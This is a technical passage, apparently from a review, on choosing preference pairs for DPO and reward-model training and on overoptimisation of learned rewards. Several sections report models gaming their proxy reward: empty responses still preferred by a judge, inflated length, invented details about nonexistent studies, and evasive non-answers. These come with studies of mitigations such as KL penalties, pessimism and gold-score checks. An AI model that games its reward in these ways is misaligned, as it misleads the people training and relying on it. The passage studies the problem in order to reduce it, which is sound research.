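Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, the two duelling-bandit rules that look for good responses, did worse than random pairs in both columns. Both rules found good responses, but under MaxMinLCB the average loser scored 4.68 out of 5, close to the average winner's 4.86. Low regret requires both options to be good, so a rule that achieves it tends to produce pairs with little contrast.

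DPO worked best with pairs of responses from two Qwen models, where the larger model's response was assumed to be better and the judge was not consulted. For DPO, then, the judge's answers mattered less than pairing a good response with a clearly worse one. The same pairs produced the weakest reward model, probably because they contain writing from only two models.

DPO gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by the bandit rules. The claim that the new rules need only one-sixth of the data is based on this result. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full original UltraFeedback dataset.

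The method reduces the number of labels needed, but not the amount of computing. Generating all the responses took an estimated 600 GPU-hours, compared with 32 for the selection loop. The one-sixth figure also leaves out the preference data used to train the frozen network under the heads, which was already a strong reward model.

Tuning may account for part of the lead over random pairs. The researchers tried 12 combinations of settings for each active rule and kept the one that scored best on the benchmarks. Random selection had no settings to tune, so the optimiser's curse biases the comparison towards the active rules. When the researchers reran the two new rules with five random seeds, the average DPO gains fell to 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice the gain from random pairs. The reward-model gains fell to 27.7 and 28.2, about the same as for random pairs.

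The DPO result is therefore much better supported than the reward-model result. It also held on three other sets of prompts, where the two rules beat random pairs by 4.7 to 6.8 points. It does not depend on AlpacaEval 2, where scores changed far more than on the other benchmarks. With that benchmark excluded, DRTS gained 8.3 points and random pairs gained 3.6.

### When random pairs did as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent benefit from active selection in online DPO. At each step of online DPO, the model being trained generates several responses to each prompt, a judge labels the selected pairs, and the model trains on them before generating the next batch.

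Their active rule follows Muldrew's approach. It first keeps the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, meaning that its own responses have low probability on average. Among those, it selects the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Random selection received the same number of labels.

The experiments covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, to OpenAI's GPT-5. After training, the same judge compared each model's responses with those of the model it started from. The team also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, to check whether the model had lost general ability. Each result averages three seeds. These six show the range:

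| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 49% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 61% | 62% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 55% | 76% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 79% | 97% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
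| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 44% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six that used a judge from the GPT-5 family. The active rule therefore did worst where the labels were probably most reliable.

The active rule was also slow. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. That is a serious drawback when a machine supplies the labels almost for free. If people had to read and judge each batch, an extra three minutes would hardly matter, but the rule would still have to produce better models.

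Oh and colleagues think active selection helps most clearly by protecting fragile models from collapse. On the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 or 12.4 benchmark points with random pairs, depending on the judge, and almost none with active selection. But results varied so much across the three seeds that a single collapsed run could account for most of each loss.

The protection did not extend to other tasks. With instructions and the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost 9.4 points under active selection and 9.6 under random. In the last row of the table, only active selection collapsed. Random selection lost more than 9 points in six of the 27 averages and active selection in three, which is too few to establish a difference.

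### A high win rate from a broken model

Oh and colleagues report runs with the weak DeBERTa judge in which win rates exceeded 0.9 while benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. In one example, a user asked what naphthalene does, and the trained Llama model replied that an election had not been rigged.

A collapsed model does not always keep a high win rate with the judge. Averaged over seeds, Qwen3-1.7B with random pairs won 98% of its comparisons and lost 5.3 points, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 11.5 points and won only 74%. The spread between seeds implies that one Llama run won only about 30%.

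Optimising against a learned judge can sometimes make responses worse. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with the Beaver judge, its average response shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the judge still preferred the model to its starting version more than 70% of the time. Choosing pairs differently won't reliably prevent this, because the labels still come from the same judge.

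### The case for near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend nearly the opposite kind of pair, one whose winner is still in doubt. They start with a fixed set of prompts, each with two responses, and want a reward model that predicts the right winner for every pair. Once the model can predict a pair's winner with high confidence, another label for that pair is wasted, even if the size of the gap between the two responses' rewards is still uncertain.

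Their practical rule picks the pair with the largest value of

(confidence width) − |estimated gap|

where the confidence width is the distance from the estimate to either end of its confidence interval. The value is positive only if the interval includes zero, so that either response could be better.

With a width of two standard deviations, the rule would compare B with C, a pair that scores 1.41. A and B are closer in quality, but that pair scores only 0.18 because the gap between them is already well known. The pair of A and D scores about 0.01, although DRTS would choose it most of the time.

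Zhao and Jun show how many labels this can save in a simple case with d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1. A rule that keeps all the estimates equally precise needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while theirs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

They also prove a more general guarantee for a second, more complicated algorithm. The leading term in the number of labels it needs is within a certain factor of the minimum for any method that is reliable on every such problem. The factor depends on the most one-sided preference in the data. It is about 3 if no response is preferred more than 95% of the time, and about 19 if the limit is 99.3%. The full bound also includes constants, logarithmic factors and the labels needed to get the algorithm started.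 The proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of fixed features, which fits a linear head on a frozen network but not a language model whose parameters are all being trained.

On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, reward models trained on pairs selected by the practical rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately, averaged over 50 runs, than those trained on pairs selected at random or by four other methods. In a second test, the trained reward models chose the best of eight new responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models, used as judges, rated the responses chosen under the practical rule above those chosen under all five alternatives, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

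Closeness alone is a poor guide to which pair to label next. In a simulation with 100 pairs, a rule that always picked the pair with the smallest estimated gap did much worse than all the others. It used its labels on 40 hard pairs that resembled one another, and these gave little information about the rest.

Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, also favour near-ties, but their aim is to find the best language model for each prompt. Their method compares two models with a probability proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that the first one wins. An evenly matched pair therefore gets 2.8 times as many comparisons as a pair in which one model has an estimated 90% chance of winning. They prove that the average shortfall in the chosen model's quality shrinks like 1/√T after T comparisons, the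 best possible rate for their problem. They also report that the method needed fewer comparisons than uniform sampling.

However, p(1 − p) is the variance of the answer, so González and colleagues' objection to choosing questions by that variance applies here too. The variance is also as high for two equally bad models, neither of which could be the best, as for two equally good ones.

### Why the findings conflict

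Much of the disagreement about near-ties comes from differences in what the labels are for. If the aim is to predict every winner, a near-tie counts as much as an obvious pair and needs more labels. If the aim is to train a language model, confusing two responses of almost equal quality does little harm, and training needs examples that push the model clearly in one direction. In ActiveUltraFeedback, the ranking of selection rules changed with the purpose. Picking the most uncertain pair was slightly better than random for the reward model but clearly worse for DPO, while using the pair of Qwen models was worse than random for the reward model but better for DPO.

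Near-ties may still help indirectly, because Zhao and Jun's reward models were also better at choosing among eight responses. Zhao and Jun do not establish how their rule would affect a language model trained on the result.

The purpose can't explain why Melikidze and colleagues and Oh and colleagues disagree, because both trained with DPO and both looked for large gaps. Their candidate pools were very different, though. One had 30 models of widely varying ability, and the other had several attempts by the same model. When Melikidze and colleagues changed the pool for DRTS, the DPO gain changed with it:

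| Pool | DPO gain (points) |
|---|---|
| All 30 models | 11.2 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 9.0 |
| 15 smallest | 7.3 |
| 15 largest | 1.7 |

With only the 15 largest models, DRTS did worse than random pairs from the full pool, which gained 4.6 points. DRTS selects pairs with a large gap in quality, and there are few of these when all the responses are similar in quality. The team did not test random pairs within the smaller pools, so it is unclear whether DRTS would still have beaten them there. Responses from a single model probably differ even less in quality, which would explain why selection made so little difference in online DPO.

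The two teams also predicted the gaps differently. ActiveUltraFeedback starts with a strong reward model, whereas the rule in online DPO uses the implicit reward of the model being trained. That reward is zero for every response at the first step, so the rule has no gaps to rank until training has moved the model away from its frozen copy. After that, the reward reflects whatever the model has learned, including its mistakes. Guo and colleagues drew responses from a single model but used a separate reward model to select prompts, and they found gains, though mostly small. This suggests that a better predictor can help even when all the responses come from one model.

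The baseline matters too, because random pairs are not equally weak under every training method. Melikidze and colleagues repeated their comparison with IPO and SimPO, two other methods that train a language model directly on comparisons:

| Training method | Random pairs | DRTS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.6 | 12.7 | 8.1 |
| IPO | 12.3 | 15.8 | 3.5 |
| SimPO | 16.6 | 18.1 | 1.5 |

In a separate check, SimPO's results varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the last difference could be chance. DRTS still reached its best performance with far fewer pairs, but with a large dataset, changing from DPO to SimPO helped more than changing from random pairs to DRTS. That gain may not come entirely from the method, because DPO went through the data three times at a higher learning rate, while the other two went through it once.

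Of these explanations, the candidate pool has the most direct evidence, because changing the pool alone removed most of DRTS's gain. A cleaner test would compare DRTS with random selection in online DPO, first on one model's own responses and then on a mixed pool, with both methods given access to the same independent reward model.

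## How far a learned reward can be optimised, and what limits the damage

When developers optimise a language model against a reward model's scores, its responses usually improve at first. But if the optimisation goes on long enough, the scores can keep rising while the true utility levels off or falls. The runs with a weak judge, in which a model kept winning comparisons as its general ability collapsed, were extreme cases of this overoptimisation.

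### The gold-model experiment

Measuring true utility throughout a training run would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by replacing people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the true utility. The experiment used language models of the GPT-3 generation and had four steps.

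1. A language model wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of prompts.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the response it scored higher.
3. The researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on up to 90,000 of these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

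They optimised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n responses and the software returns the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters to make responses with high proxy scores more likely.

KL divergence measures how far either method has moved from the starting model. It is the average of log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) over the optimised model's responses y, where π and π₀ are the probabilities of a response after and before optimisation. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling there is a simple formula:

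KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

As Wahi notes, this is strictly an upper bound. The true figure is lower when responses tie.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score R, measured from the starting model's average:

best-of-n: R = d (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it, and each method has its own values of α and β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The other formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope at zero is infinite.

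Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-n formula. The slope of the curve is then 1 − 0.5d, which reaches zero at d = 2. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 samples.

| Samples n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

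The peak is broad. Sixteen samples give 90% of the greatest possible gain, and 10,000 give 81%. In general, the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the greatest possible gain.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where its value is βd. If α is 0.45 and β is 0.15, the peak is 1.11, at a KL divergence of 55 nats. In the experiment, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. A KL limit that suits one method is therefore a poor guide to the right limit for the other.

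Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons gave much better results, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

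The optimiser's curse explains part of the gap between proxy and gold scores, but not the fall in gold scores. If the gold scores and the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

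The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples it was an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and with 30,000 it was one about a pothole, at 0.55.

The gold model also made the problem simpler than it is with human judges. Its labels never contradicted each other, and because it was itself a reward model, it and the proxies may have shared errors that the experiment could not detect. Human judges can also prefer a response that only looks right.

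### When the curve need not fall

Whether more optimisation helps depends on how true utility varies with the proxy score. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse this by ranking all of a model's possible responses by proxy score. As n grows, best-of-n sampling chooses from closer and closer to the top of this ranking. They distinguish four cases:

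| True utility, going up the proxy's ranking | Effect of raising n |
|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Keeps improving |
| Rises, then falls | Improves, then declines |
| Falls, then rises | Declines, then recovers |
| Falls throughout | Declines from the start |

In the two middle cases, the first phase may be missing. If utility peaks low in the ranking, even two samples can be worse than one.

The paper's theorem that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward is too strong. It holds when true utility has at most one turning point along the ranking, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose a response is useful if it ranks between the 50th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and useless otherwise. The chance of a useful response is then 49% with one sample, 92% with five, 6% with 500 and almost 100% with 100,000, so the curve turns twice. The gold scores for the sponge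 question also rose, fell and rose again.

For best-of-n sampling, the damage is also limited, because the average true utility approaches that of the top-ranked responses as n grows. Gao and colleagues' formula has no lower limit, so it must eventually fail if true utility is bounded.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one that treats the data and the KL divergence as two separate limits. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward grows roughly like

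√( min( log M, K ) )

Their theoretical model assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the others, so the best possible strategy is to find the best relevant response among those 2M. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly, which leads to an upper bound on the gain of

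σ √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

If p is 0.1, raising M from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises the data's part of this ceiling from 3.3σ to 4.9σ, and the matching KL budget from 5.3 to 12.2 nats. As a rule of thumb, ten times as many comparisons support a KL budget about 2.3 nats larger, which in best-of-n sampling means about ten times as many samples.

In this model, exceeding the budget wastes effort but does no harm. The proof scores each response by its posterior mean, so with a correct prior the true reward levels off at the ceiling. The true reward can fall only if the reward model is wrong in a way that its own uncertainty does not reflect.

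The team tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the value of n that gave the highest gold score on new prompts. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line. The data therefore rule out fast growth but barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy's peaks slightly better. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed language model, so they did not test whether the formula also holds when training changes the model.

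### Proxy and true scores in recent training runs

In newer reinforcement-learning runs, the true score has sometimes levelled off instead of falling. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models from the Qwen and Llama families for 600 steps against learned proxies. Their gold score was the average of the scores from two larger reward models. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the rise in proxy score had no matching rise in gold score. In the run they describe in most detail, the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat.

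The models' behaviour changed seriously even though the average stayed flat. The researchers asked the models about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. The models invented details in 83% and 95% of their answers before training, and in 97% and 100% after training against the Qwen proxy. Models trained against the Llama proxy instead became evasive, leaving 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%.

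The true score can also collapse. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, using as the proxy a hand-written formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. During training, the proxy score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0%, the level of guessing, to 7.2%.

Almost all of that fall came from missing answers. The share of responses with an answer in the required format dropped from 90% to 11%, because responses grew until the length limit cut off their final line. When the model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, up from 56%, but it answered only about 35 questions. The collapse depended on both a crude proxy and a tight length limit, so its size is a poor guide to what would happen with a learned reward model.

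Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

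### Limiting the KL divergence

The most common safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward during training, proportional to the KL divergence between the model and its starting point. Moving further from the starting point then improves the objective only if the proxy score rises by more than the penalty does.

A hard limit on KL divergence also limits the damage. The inequality that Aouad and colleagues use to bound the gain also bounds the loss. If true rewards under the starting model are normal with standard deviation σ, the average true reward of a model within K nats of it can be at most σ√(2K) lower. The largest possible loss is σ when K is 0.5 and 2.8σ when K is 4. This holds however bad the reward model is, but the same limit applies to the possible gain.

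In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It held the model at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with the penalty preventing a fall in the gold score. With a weight of 0.001, the score fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, while with weights of 0.01 and 0.05, each run only once, it fell by at most 0.007.

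Sahoo and Shenk's run also had a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.02, but accuracy still collapsed. A penalty only helps if it is strong enough relative to the proxy's rewards, and the right strength differs between studies because their rewards have different scales.

More fundamentally, KL divergence measures how much the responses have changed, not whether they have improved. Wahi points out that even a small change can do harm if it makes a high-scoring bad response more common. Suppose a bad response has a one-in-a-billion chance of being produced and gets a proxy score 10,000 points too high. Raising that chance to 1% adds only 0.15 nats of KL divergence, less than choosing the better of two samples does, yet it raises the average proxy score by 100 points. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved in 2024 that a KL penalty can fail in this way when the proxy's errors are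 heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows.

Khalaf and colleagues mention chi-squared divergence as an alternative. It averages the squared relative change in each response's probability, so it severely penalises making a very rare response common. The same shift to 1% would give a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. The disadvantage is that this penalty also applies to rare responses that are excellent.

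### Adding uncertainty before a test, subtracting it before use

A KL limit treats all unfamiliar responses alike, whereas pessimistic scoring uses the surrogate's uncertainty about each candidate. It subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the candidate's predicted utility. Many of the acquisition rules in earlier sections favoured uncertain candidates, which can also be right because those rules select candidates to test rather than to use.

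For example, two candidates, one familiar and one unfamiliar, might come from a population whose true utilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted utility | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Standard error | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Prediction plus one standard error | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Prediction minus one standard error | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Posterior mean | 0.99 | 0.60 |

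If the person can compare the two candidates before choosing, the software should propose the unfamiliar one. It has a 29% chance of being better, and if it loses, the person keeps the familiar one. If the person's answer is reliable, the expected utility of the winner is 1.12, compared with 0.99 for using the familiar candidate without a test.

If nobody will test the choice, picking the unfamiliar candidate lowers the expected utility to 0.60. Its prediction is higher, but the optimiser's curse implies that much of the difference is probably error. Subtracting the standard error gives the right choice here.

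If we trust the posterior, we can optimise its mean without subtracting a further penalty. A penalty makes sense when a bad outcome would be especially harmful, or when we doubt the prior. Reward models usually output raw predictions rather than posterior means, which is another reason for caution.

The same change of sign applies within a single language-model project. ActiveUltraFeedback used the spread between its reward-model heads to pick responses that might be very good or very bad, and a judge then compared them. When a developer trains a language model on the resulting scores, no judge checks each response, so the developer should subtract the spread. Because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, this spread should be calculated from the difference between a response's score and that of a reference response to the same prompt, rather than from its raw score.

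Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 theoretical result by Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao, who showed that a model optimised against the best-fitting reward can fail where one optimised against a pessimistic estimate succeeds. The guarantee for the pessimistic method requires the comparisons to cover the relevant responses well enough. The method cannot identify a good response that is unlike anything in the data, and too much pessimism keeps the model close to what it already does.

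### Ensembles that share an error

Pessimistic scoring needs an estimate of uncertainty, which for neural networks often comes from an ensemble. Developers can subtract the spread between the members' scores or use the lowest score. Neither method helps much when all the members overrate the same bad response.

Aouad and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation. An ensemble did not help in Wang and colleagues' tests, even though it combined proxies built from two different model families. When they trained against the lower of the two proxies' scores, independent judges preferred the final model's responses to the starting model's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% when they used no remedy. Both proxies had learned from the same comparisons, neither could check facts, and the responses grew to 728 tokens on average. The study does not establish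 which of these caused the poor result.

More preference data reduced the errors more reliably. When Wang and colleagues chose the best of 64 responses, 42% of the proxy's gain was false for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for those trained on 20,000 and 17% for those trained on 80,000. This share was almost the same whether or not the proxy came from the same family as the language model.

### Conservative surrogates

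In offline design optimisation, engineers have a fixed set of measured designs and must propose new ones without further tests. Brandon Trabucco and colleagues' conservative objective models, published in 2021, build the caution into the surrogate itself, so no separate estimate of uncertainty is needed. Training repeats three steps:

1. Start from the recorded designs and change them step by step to raise their predicted utility.
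2. Treat the resulting designs as suspicious, because the optimiser found them by exploiting the surrogate.
3. Refit the surrogate so that it still matches the measurements but predicts lower utility for the suspicious designs.

The refit minimises

(error on the measurements) + w × (average prediction for suspicious designs − average prediction for recorded designs)

where w sets the degree of caution. This penalty would also suit comparisons, because adding a constant to every utility changes both averages equally and leaves their difference unchanged.

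In the running example, one surrogate agreed with both of the person's answers but gave its best predicted value to 10, an untested setting. Step 1 would move from the tested settings to 10, and step 3 would then worsen the predicted value at 10 without contradicting either answer.

Trabucco and colleagues reported that their method outperformed several earlier ones on problems that included designing protein sequences, robot shapes and superconducting materials. Those problems used numerical measurements, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well the method would work with preference data.

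The penalty lowers promising predictions whether or not they are correct. If the surrogate had correctly predicted the deeper valley around 8, the same procedure would have lowered the prediction there too. Choosing w is also difficult, because the engineer cannot test a few proposals to see whether the surrogate is too conservative or not conservative enough.

### Stopping early

Developers can also save copies of the model during training, have people judge responses from each, and release the best copy. These judgements must be independent of the reward model, because its score alone does not show when responses are getting worse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose training reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

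For best-of-n sampling, Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune method automates the choice of n. It takes a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores, calculates how the average true score would change with n, and finds the peak. It can also tune a softer rule that picks among the n responses at random, favouring those with higher proxy scores. In one test, the proxy misjudged only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more samples, the tuned soft rule gave an average true reward about 10% higher than always taking the response with the highest proxy score. In some other tests, the proxy was so poor that the best choice was not to use it.

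Locating the peak exactly can take many judgements. Showing that one copy is better than another by a margin of two standard errors takes about 2,500 judgements if it wins 52% of the time, and about 100 if it wins 60%. But copies this hard to tell apart are almost equally good, and in the worked example any number of samples from 16 to 10,000 kept at least 81% of the gain. A bigger risk is testing many copies on the same judgements and then quoting the winner's score, which will be too high because of the optimiser's curse. Scoring the winner on a final set of new judgements gives an unbiased figure.

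Stopping early limits the loss but cannot raise the peak. That requires a better reward model.

### Fresh comparisons on the optimised model's responses

A reward model learns mostly from responses written before optimisation began, so it is least reliable on the new kinds of response that optimisation produces. Developers can collect comparisons of those new responses, retrain the reward model and continue optimising. GLISp follows the same cycle, refitting its surrogate after every trial.

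Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their fitted curve. If the model covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final score is

R = d (α − β log d + β log k)

With α at 0.45, β at 0.15 and d at 7.4, one round gives 1.11 and four rounds give 2.64. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds. Gao and colleagues did not run several rounds to test either assumption.

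An updated reward model can be overoptimised as quickly as the one it replaces. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), new judgements from an expert model corrected the proxy reward model. But when the proxy learned only from the expert's scores, training overoptimised it again within 200 steps in every round. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments resisted overoptimisation better, perhaps because comments, unlike scores, can specify what is wrong with a response.

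Spreading checks against the gold score throughout training may work better than adding them in occasional rounds. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy score with the gold score for a random share of responses, and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the response by more than a set tolerance. When they checked fewer responses, they raised the penalty in proportion, so its expected value for a given excess stayed the same.

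| Share of responses checked | Relative size of fine | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| 5% | 0 | 68.0% |

Frequent checks with small penalties did better than rare checks with large ones, probably in part because a few huge penalties made the training signal erratic. Checking only the responses that two proxies scored very differently gave 73.1%, but the lead over random checks at the planned rate of 5% could be chance. That rule also required more checks as training went on, because the share of responses it selected rose to 8.2%. People would find it hard to supply the numerical gold scores these checks used, but they could compare a checked response with a reference response instead.

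Choosing pairs as the answers come in can also let the same number of comparisons cover more responses. Aouad and colleagues' construction for a single prompt compares every pair in a fixed group. With 1,000 comparisons, that covers about 44 responses, and if the rewards are normally distributed, the best response is on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the judge never makes mistakes, comparing each new response with the best so far covers 1,001 responses, and the best is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. A real judge makes mistakes, so some of the comparisons would have to repeat earlier ones.

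Fresh comparisons cannot correct an error that the judges make. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that a language model and its evaluator can adapt to each other in ways that preserve a shared blind spot. If judges consistently prefer confident answers to accurate ones, each new round of labels teaches the reward model the same preference. Developers then need a different kind of evidence, such as the results of checking claims against a database or running the code the model wrote.
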